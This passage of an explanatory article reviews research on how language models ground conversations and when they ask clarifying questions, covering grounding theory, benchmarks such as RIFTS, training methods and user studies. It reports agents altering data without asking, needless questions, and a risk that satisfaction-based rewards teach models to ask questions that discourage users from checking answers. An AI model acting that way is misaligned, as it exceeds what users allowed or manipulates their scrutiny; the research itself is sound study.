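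Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting a relevant next contribution, an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh", a demonstration such as a paraphrase, and repeating the partner's words exactly. People expect stronger evidence when more depends on accuracy, so they repeat a telephone number but not a piece of gossip. They also expect each piece of evidence to need only weaker evidence in reply, which is why they don't acknowledge each other's acknowledgements forever.

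So giving a relevant answer is a way of accepting a question, and the answer can also expose a misunderstanding. In another recording, a man asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. He replies that he meant who decides the asking price. People also guess what their partner means and rely on being corrected, so a model that answers at once is doing what people ordinarily do. It may be at fault only when a person would have stopped to ask.

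### What typing changes

Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to minimise their combined effort, and that the medium determines how much effort each move takes. They compare media on eight properties: whether the partners share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can send at the same time, keep their turns in order, can reread messages, and can revise them before sending. Face-to-face conversation has all but the last two. Typed chat typically lacks the first three, but lets people reread messages.

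An "uh-huh" takes almost no effort in speech because the listener can say it while the other person is talking. In typed chat, it may interrupt the other typist. Changing speakers also takes more effort than in speech, and Clark and Brennan observed in 1991 that people at keyboards respond by doing more within each turn. Some preference for long turns and few acknowledgements would therefore be reasonable in a chatbot too.

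With a chatbot, though, nearly all the effort falls on the user, since the model can write a page in seconds. Suppose a user needs 20 seconds to read and answer a clarification question, and 60 seconds to read a wrong answer and correct it. If *p* is the probability that the model would guess wrong, asking saves time when

*p* × 60 > 20,

or when *p* is above one in three. If the model acts on its guess and the user loses an hour undoing the damage, the threshold drops to one in 180. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the question settles the matter, but they show why no single rate of asking could be right for every task.

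### Taking over from people in the middle of a conversation

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 typed conversations from each of three collections: one of emotional support, one of English teaching and one of requests for charity donations. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message in that role. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages, and its labels mostly matched the researchers' own on a test sample.

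They counted three acts. A listener asks a clarification question to clear up something the partner has said, as when a pupil says she is the leader of her class and the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?" In a follow-up question, the listener takes the partner's words as understood and asks for more. An acknowledgement signals only that the listener has understood.

| Share of messages | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification questions |
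|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, people | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Emotional support, GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Teaching, people | 12.0% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| Teaching, GPT-3.5 | 11.6% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, people | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| Persuasion, GPT-3.5 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. (Averaging the nine differences in the table gives about 73%.) The gap varied a lot, and GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the English teachers did. Part of the acknowledgement gap also comes from the definition, which counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. When a woman said her friends were upset that she was leaving for a new job, GPT-3.5 wrote that it could understand why that would make her feel down, but its message didn't count because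 it went on to give advice. The human supporter had asked whether she was happy about the new job, and that difference is harder to attribute to the definition.

Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the model used grounding acts in the same places as people. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. For example, if two people each ask a follow-up question in 20% of their turns, chance alone makes them agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

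GPT-3.5's agreement with the original speakers averaged 0.11 for both follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and close to zero for clarification questions. Even two good supporters may choose different moments to ask, so perfect agreement is unlikely. The researchers therefore had therapists and counsellors continue 50 of the emotional-support conversations, with two people continuing each one. Their agreement with each other was 0.36 for follow-up questions, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarification questions, though the last figure is based on only four questions.

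### Which stage of training makes the difference

An older version of GPT-3.5, trained to follow single instructions, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of its emotional-support messages, slightly more than people did. The chat version asked them in 10.8% of its messages and GPT-4 in 12.3%. OpenAI has not published enough about these models to explain the difference, so Shaikh and colleagues studied open models whose training they could examine stage by stage.

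They trained Mistral 7B on examples of good answers and then on preferences. They also tested versions of Llama 7B trained with two preference methods: DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and PPO, which uses a reward model.

| Emotional support | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, example answers | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
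| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama, pretraining only | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama, example answers | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

Preference training lowered the rate of follow-up questions in all three comparisons, but its other effects varied. Mistral's acknowledgements rose well above the human rate, and its clarification questions became slightly more common, as did Llama's after PPO. Llama with only pretraining asked clarification questions about as often as people did, so a model can evidently learn to ask them from text.

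The timing of the acts worsened more consistently. The models' agreement with people on when to use them fell for all three acts in every comparison, and in Mistral it tended to fall further as preference training continued. Training on example answers had no such effect. Shaikh and colleagues' conclusion that preference training "erodes" grounding is therefore right about when models use these acts, but only partly right about how often.

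Models may rarely check that they have understood because their training discourages questions. In UltraFeedback, the collection of model-generated ratings used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A rater who grades one reply at a time never sees how the user would have answered a question, and so has little reason to reward asking it.

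Telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarification and follow-up questions, but not too many, raised its follow-up rate from 10.8% to 42.3%, about 1.5 times the human rate. The researchers call the improvement in timing minimal, but for follow-up questions, agreement with people on when to ask more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, which is not so far below the therapists' 0.36. The instruction failed more clearly with clarification questions, which stayed rare and matched people's timing no better than chance.

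### Who repairs the conversation in real chats

Playing a therapist is not how most people use a chatbot. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of about 55,000 conversations with OpenAI models from a collection called WildChat and about 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison they used 490 conversations in which a person played the assistant. They sorted grounding acts into three groups:

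- **Advancing acts** show that the conversation is going well. They include acknowledgements, follow-up questions and requests, and an ordinary relevant reply.
- **Disambiguating acts** deal with uncertainty. They include clarification questions and "overresponses", which give more than the user reasonably asked for.
- **Addressing acts** deal with a failure. A user can repair it ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), reword the request, or start a new session and try again.

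Shaikh and colleagues say that overresponses flout the maxim of Quantity, but they mean only that the assistant breaks it.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and marked 45% of the chatbots' turns as overresponses, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants. Chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6% of theirs. Users repaired the chatbot's misunderstandings in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for people talking to a human assistant. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

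The people playing assistants clarified in only 2% of their turns, the same rate as the chatbots. The researchers' summary, that models clarify three times less often than humans, compares assistants with users. The human assistants asked more follow-up questions and gave far fewer overresponses, and their users had less to repair. The tasks also differed, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, so the human rate isn't a target for chatbots. Still, these logs don't show that chatbots ask for clarification less than a person would in the same job.

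The logs also show that trouble clusters. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first message addressed a failure was 0.12, and after one such message the chance that the next would be another was 0.30. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but the same pattern would appear if some conversations were simply harder than others. Suppose 80% of conversations have a 5% chance of failure at each turn and 20% have a 40% chance. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12. A first failure makes it likely that the conversation is one of the hard ones, and the chance of a second is

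(0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.40²) / 0.12 ≈ 0.28,

even though no failure causes another. An early repair is still a useful warning that the model should check more carefully, whether or not it makes later trouble more likely.

### A benchmark that rewards questions

Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, to test whether models ask when they should. To choose the messages, they trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict, from a user's message alone, what kind of grounding act the user's *next* message will contain. This is hard without the assistant's reply, and the forecaster scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For each kind of act, the researchers kept the messages for which the forecaster was right and most confident.

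| The forecaster expects the user to | Example | Response that scores |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | A request to name a technical blog | A follow-up question |
| Deal with a failure | A request to predict a football match | A clarification question |
| Clear something up | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarification question |
| Do none of these | A request to convert one programming data type into another | Neither |

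Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% that random guessing would give. They almost never asked a question, so they were right 96% of the time when none was needed and about 2% of the time when one was. A program that never asks would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 messages in the test set need no question.

As a remedy, Shaikh and colleagues used a forecaster to decide when to add an instruction to ask for clarification. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%, far above the other models, but a program that always asked would score 50%, because half of the test messages call for a clarification question. The remedy also benefits from how the researchers selected the messages. They trained separate forecasters to choose the test messages and to trigger the instruction, but both learned from the same kind of data, and the test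 contains only messages on which such a forecaster was confident. The remedy would work less well on ordinary messages.

The scoring also assumes that a user who was unhappy with an answer would have preferred a question. This is plausible when a user pastes in some code and says nothing else, but doubtful for the football prediction, where the model may lack recent results that the user can't supply. It is also doubtful for tailbone pain, where a list of common causes followed by "Did you fall recently?" may help the user more than the question alone. RIFTS shows convincingly that these models hardly ever took the initiative, but its scores don't measure how often they should have.

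### Models from the past year

The newest model in the published RIFTS results is o3-mini, from early 2025. Tests of more recent models use different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with the RIFTS scores, but they show whether models have started asking clarifying questions.

Given ordinary requests and no special instructions, models mostly haven't checked that they have understood. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models ambiguous general questions, database queries and requests for charts. For example, someone who wants to see performance by "seniority" might mean age, rank or years in the company. A simulated user with one interpretation in mind answered relevant questions and corrected wrong guesses, but volunteered nothing else. The models usually answered at once. Between 19% and 38% of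 conversations with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained no wrong guess and no repeated or irrelevant question.

Dutta and colleagues ran each of 1,142 general questions once for every interpretation, making 3,649 runs. A model that always answers at once with the same interpretation can be right in at most one run per question, or 31% of runs. On these questions, 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 31% of Claude Opus 4.6's were clean, which is about as well as a model can do without asking for clarification. A model that asked one or two good clarifying questions each time could have come close to 100%.

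Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity solved one problem and created another:

| GPT-5.4 | Wrong guesses per conversation | Average length | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, no instruction | 0.81 | 1.9 | 32% |
| General questions, told to ask | 0.28 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Database queries, no instruction | 0.89 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Database queries, told to ask | 0.34 | 3.3 | 17% |
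| Charts, no instruction | 1.16 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Charts, told to ask | 0.73 | 2.3 | 30% |

On general questions, the model asked about something it had already asked or the user had already settled 1.8 times per conversation. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 600 conversations and then wrote a more detailed instruction, which raised the share of clean conversations to between 32% and 45%. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found that instructions alone made models ask every time or ask vaguely, and they propose training to fix this.

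Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, ask clarifying questions more often than chatbots, but the rates vary widely. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on ambiguous tasks. The models asked before changing anything in 57% of runs and changed data without asking in 39%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that in long office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. GPT-5.2's questions tended to be specific, such as whether to use the first quarter of the financial year or the calendar year, while Claude's were broader.

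Newer models don't always ask for clarification more often. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models had to place pieces by following a helper's instructions. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%. When the pieces were described in text, the rates were 1.6%, 23.8% and 8.8%.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and tools. How often the agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Developers may therefore be able to get more questions by changing the harness instead of retraining the model.

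### Do models ask in the right places?

Models rarely ask for clarification even when they can tell that a request is ambiguous, so a failure to notice ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the low rates. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

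The word "knowing" in the title overstates the result. Most of the models did markedly worse on the clear questions, often calling those ambiguous too, and a program that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. The study does show that models can call a question ambiguous and still answer it without comment, but they may not distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones well enough to ask for clarification only when it is needed.

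Results in reference games, in which one player describes an item so that another can pick it out, are also mixed. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini tended to ask about the items on which it would otherwise have made more errors, as a sensible listener would. But only 42% of the questions from an open 72-billion-parameter Qwen model were relevant to the task. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing information, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for too much clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, and that Gemini models had asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

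Asking a good question also doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. *FinInteract* (2026) tested 16 models on ambiguous questions about company accounts. The models usually recognised the kind of ambiguity and asked about it, but being able to ask did not raise accuracy in 11 of them, and forcing four rounds of questions lowered it. When the researchers supplied the missing context at the start, every model they tested this way answered at least 93% of the questions correctly. Using information gathered over several turns was evidently harder than working from a complete request.

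Clarifying questions can work well in a narrower setting. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used an assistant that turns questions into database queries. The assistant asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions they worded themselves, but only 1.8% of prepared ones. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 40 succeeded, 36 of them in a single round.

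### Should an assistant simply do what it is told?

Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter may find a series of questions about it tiresome. Clark and Schaefer's account supports replying directly, because a relevant reply is already evidence of understanding. Counting only clarification questions and acknowledgements therefore misses the most common way people accept what a partner says. A draft can also be a quick way to check understanding, because the user can see what is wrong with it more easily than they could have specified everything in advance.

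This works only if the answer reveals the guess. The man who asked who "evaluates" a property could tell from the answer that his partner had misunderstood. Su and Cardie give the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. If the answer is only a name, the user may assume it refers to the film they had in mind. Starting with "In the 1982 film, it was..." adds six words and lets them notice a wrong guess. Such an answer serves much the same purpose as a clarification question without requiring another turn, but RIFTS would not count it as one.

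Users can also discard a bad draft easily, but they can't easily undo a sent email or a deleted file. With the invented figures above, if a wrong guess would waste an hour of the user's time, the model should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. The 39% of runs in which agents changed data before asking are therefore more worrying than a chatbot's habit of answering at once. But agents can also ask too often. On clear tasks, the agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* stopped to ask a needless question in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often and also completed the fewest of these tasks. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests another drawback, which is that answering a model's questions can make users feel understood and less inclined to check the result.

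Agents also can't ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect. Huang and colleagues took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the restrictions unclear, or left them out. Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. With unclear restrictions, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the incomplete work but prevent few of these violations. In half of the runs with unclear restrictions, nobody had told the agents about the restriction, and a new human assistant might have broken it too. Still, users who want an agent to stay out of certain files should say so at the start instead of expecting it to ask.

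## Training models to ask questions, and the effect on users

Raters who grade one reply at a time have little reason to reward a question, so developers can get models to ask more questions by changing what training rewards. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that such raters may even prefer a guess because it looks more complete than a question.

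In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code straight away, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks about the details first. A language model scoring the two replies for helpfulness gave the code the higher score, although the code was wrong. When the score also covered the next two or three turns, the reply that asked about the details scored far higher.

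### When asking pays

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use decision theory to work out whether a question is worth the user's trouble. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the user wants θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) the value of action *a* if she does. A model that acts at once can expect at best

*V*(*b*) = the highest value of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*) for any action *a*.

If the model asks a question first, it uses the answer to update its probabilities from *b* to *b*′. The value of the question is the average of *V*(*b*′) over the possible answers, minus *V*(*b*). The model should ask the question when this value is greater than the burden on the user.

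Suppose a user tells an assistant to book "the early train", and there is an 80% chance she means the 7:10 and a 20% chance she means the 7:40. The right ticket is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. Booking the 7:10 without asking is worth 8 on average, and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. A rater who sees only the first reply would give the booking 8 on average and the question 0.

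Now suppose she only wants to know whether the early train has a café, and the right answer is worth 2. Guessing is worth 1.6 and asking is worth 1, so the assistant should guess. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" gets one of these cases wrong, because the chance of guessing right is 80% in both. If both trains have a café, the question is worthless, because neither answer would change the reply.

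Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 settings, their method matched or beat every alternative, such as asking a fixed number of questions, even after they had tuned the alternatives. But it asked too many questions when the penalty for each one was high. In one game, at the highest penalty they tried, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

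The method also needs accurate probabilities. If the assistant assigned a 95% probability to the user meaning the 7:10, it would calculate the question's value as 0.5 and book without asking, although the true value was 2. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases, where a wrong guess matters more.

### Rating a question by what follows it

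*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) describes an early training method that rewarded questions for bringing out a simulated user's preferences. GPT-4 generated 110 users and wrote ideal answers tailored to each user for everyday requests, such as one for a wine to go with steak. This gave 25,500 combinations of user and request. A small model, Mistral 7B, then questioned another model that played the user. For each combination used in training, the researchers generated ten conversations and kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They trained Mistral on its questions in the conversations they kept, then repeated the process.

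After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The training had to include the model's own final answers, because a model trained only on questions got worse at answering. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers instead made the model invent details, probably because those answers relied on facts about the user that never came up in the conversation.

Zhang, Knox and Choi rated clarifying questions by whether they led to the right answer. They took factual questions for which people had recorded several acceptable answers, and treated each as the answer a different user wanted. A simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. If a direct answer satisfies one user in four and a clarifying question leads to the right answer for three, the clarifying question is preferred. If the two tie, the direct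 answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses expected answers or gives wrong ones:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained with a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
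| Always asks, then trained on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Rating clarifying questions by the final answer beat the ordinary reward model by four to six points. The advantage was larger on unambiguous questions (about seven points) than on ambiguous ones (three to five), even though the method was meant to resolve ambiguity. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. Hints from the simulated user could also explain the result. The simulated user could see the right answer while replying, and although the researchers threw out replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still give hints that a real person, who doesn't know the answer, could not.

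The model that chose when to ask was also poor at detecting ambiguity. The version based on Llama 2 distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random with the same frequency. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly.

*CollabLLM* extends the idea to longer conversations and to replies of any kind. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal, and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average, over these continuations, of

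task success − a penalty for length + a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model merely told to ask questions. The trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the untrained one, and its accuracy in mathematics was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. Its documents were also slightly closer to the articles the simulated user had in mind. They report an average improvement of 18.5% relative to the low starting scores.

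They also had 201 people write a document with one of the assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used ordinary Llama, and finished 10.4% sooner. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether good questions shorten a conversation. Some users complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

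### Teaching a model when not to ask

Models trained with newer methods ask fewer needless questions, at least on requests like those used in training. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete requests that people had made to a commercial assistant. For example, they changed "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" to "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked about fewer than 11% of the vague requests.

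The researchers then had a stronger model propose questions at each point in a conversation, and mapped out where each question could lead. They rewarded a question for the missing details it brought out at once and for how well the conversations after it turned out. This training changed Qwen3.5-27B's behaviour far more selectively than an instruction to ask did:

| Share of requests the model asked about | Purpose unclear | Purpose and details missing | Complete |
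|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Some of these questions would annoy a real user. One of the requests with an unclear purpose reads "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." A cooperative person would infer that the user wants a summary and write it, but on the benchmark this is scored as a failure to ask. The researchers also made the training and test requests in the same way, so the model may have learned to recognise requests with words removed. On ambiguous factual questions from another collection, it asked only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

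Developers can also directly set the reward a model gets for asking a question. *ProactiveBench* (2026) describes training models that interpret images with a smaller reward for asking for help than for answering correctly. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a request for help 0.75, the model does best to answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. When the researchers rewarded asking as much as a right answer, the model had no reason to risk answering.

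Other methods reward the quality of each question. Li and colleagues measure how much a question and its answer raise the probability of the right final answer. They use a fixed model so that the standard doesn't shift during training. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software tasks, rewards questions about information that affects whether the task succeeds and that the user can supply. It penalizes questions that the original request already answers and generic ones that would fit any task.

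### When an agent should interrupt its user

An agent working on a long task may have many chances to ask, and each question interrupts someone. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited how many optional questions eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, could ask simulated customers. The researchers counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable.

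| Questions allowed | Attention used, compared with no limit | Task score | Share of the benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 49.4 | 100% |
| Three | 64% | 46.6 | 80% |
| Two | 48% | 45.4 | 71% |
| One | 27% | 42.3 | 49% |

Agents limited to one question kept 86% of their task score but only about half of the gain from asking, because they would have scored about 35 without asking anything. The first few questions were therefore worth much more than the later ones. Models also differed greatly in how much they gained per question. On telephone-company tasks, GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from an average of 5.7 questions, while GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6.

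People find avoidable questions more tiring than long ones. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, 75% of their clear preferences about which was more tiring matched the attention measure. Nearly all of that agreement came from whether the questions were worth asking. Under the same limits, agents that checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers used 13% less of the user's attention and scored only slightly lower. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method did worse than a simple limit, so estimating the value of a question is harder in practice than it looks from the formula.

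Telling an agent how busy its user is can help too. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 benefited more from each question when its instructions described the user as a busy executive than when they described someone available to answer.

The decision gets harder when several agents share one person. In the model of Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent that lacks a fact can search old records for it, ask, or get on with work that doesn't need it. If the fact is in the records with probability *p*, and each search would find it there with probability α, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

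*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*).

When both *p* and α are one half, this falls from 25% to 17% to 10% over the first three searches, so the agent should eventually stop looking and ask. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. But its question may delay another agent's more urgent one. Across 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had 18% to 31% lower costs than three common rules for when to ask. An agent therefore needs to consider more than its own uncertainty when deciding when to interrupt.

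### How questions change the way people check answers

Most of these studies measure how asking a question affects the answer, but Chengbo Zheng and three colleagues, in *Is That Clear?*, measured how it affects the person who reads the answer. They recruited 180 people online for six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, a smart lock or a car, renting a flat, planning a trip to New York, and arranging a group dinner. Each person worked through three of these with an assistant whose replies the researchers had prepared. One reply was correct, and each of the other two broke one of the requirements listed on the screen.

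Half the participants got the reply straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences and got a reply that followed their answers. The assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision. For the smart lock, the requirements included installation within a week, and one question was whether the participant would rather install it themselves. A faulty reply could respect that preference but still recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

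| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct replies unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty replies unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions also named the planted error less often (30% of faulty replies, compared with 38%), but that difference could be due to chance. Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher either.

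Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit, since people asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences after answering questions. They were about as good at telling correct replies from faulty ones with questions as without them. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept either kind.

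The location of the error also mattered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with an error in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was in the other part. They named the error in 23% of the first group of replies and 37% of the second. The 43% is close to the 39% among people who got no questions, so most of the extra acceptance of faulty replies involved errors in the topics the assistant had asked about.

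Zheng and colleagues suggest that when people answer a question and see their answer reflected in the reply, they feel that the topic is settled. In Clark's terms, the exchange has grounded the user's preference for self-installation, because the assistant has shown that it registered the preference. But this doesn't show that the lock will arrive on time, which depends on a separate requirement and on the seller's delivery dates.

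The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from this feeling. The people who had answered questions also got replies that suited them better, because the other group's replies were based on randomly chosen preferences. To separate the two explanations, researchers could collect everyone's preferences on a form beforehand and give both groups equally personal replies. The participants weren't spending their own money, and might have checked more carefully before buying a real lock.

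Clarifying questions could still reduce the number of faulty replies people accept, but at the acceptance rates in this experiment, they would have to cut the share of faulty replies by more than a quarter (39/52 = 0.75). The experiment could not measure whether they would, because the researchers fixed the number of errors in advance. The researchers recommend that assistants check their replies more carefully on the topics they have asked about, but they did not test this.

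Both groups received the same number of faulty replies, but the people who had answered questions were more satisfied. A developer who rewards a model for satisfying its users could therefore teach it to ask questions that mainly discourage them from checking its replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi's method carries less of this risk because it compares the final answer with known correct answers.

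## Building shared terms and shared knowledge over many turns

An assistant that asks how someone wants a smart lock installed can use the answer in its next reply. Partners who keep working together can save much more effort, because once they agree on a name for something, they no longer have to describe it. As their common ground grows, they can therefore say less and still satisfy the maxim of Quantity.

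### From "a person who's ice skating" to "the ice skater"

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, watched this happen in eight pairs of students. Each student had the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, odd shapes built from seven simple pieces, and a screen stood between the two. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They did this six times, with a new order each time. One director's descriptions of the same figure went like this:

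| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

Across all the pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the number of turns they took fell from 3.7 to about 1. In a later experiment, reported in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words for a figure at first, 11 in the third round and 4 in the sixth.

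In the second round, "a person" became "the person", because the director could now assume that the matcher knew which person he meant. The question mark stands for a rising tone, which invited the matcher to object. When a matcher had trouble, the two worked on the description together. One director called a figure "the rabbit", heard a doubtful "uh", and added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Pairs settled 18% of the figures with a plain description and an "okay" in the first round, and 84% in the last.

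Descriptions also got shorter within each round, since fewer cards remained to choose from. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that if the number of remaining cards were all that mattered, the drop should have been as steep in the last round as in the first. Instead, it shrank from 4.6 words per card to 0.4. These figures overstate the support for their theory a little, because descriptions were also about five times shorter by the last round. As a share of the average description, the drop went from about 11% to 5%. Earlier research they cite provides better evidence that the listener matters, since speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

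### Names that belong to a pair

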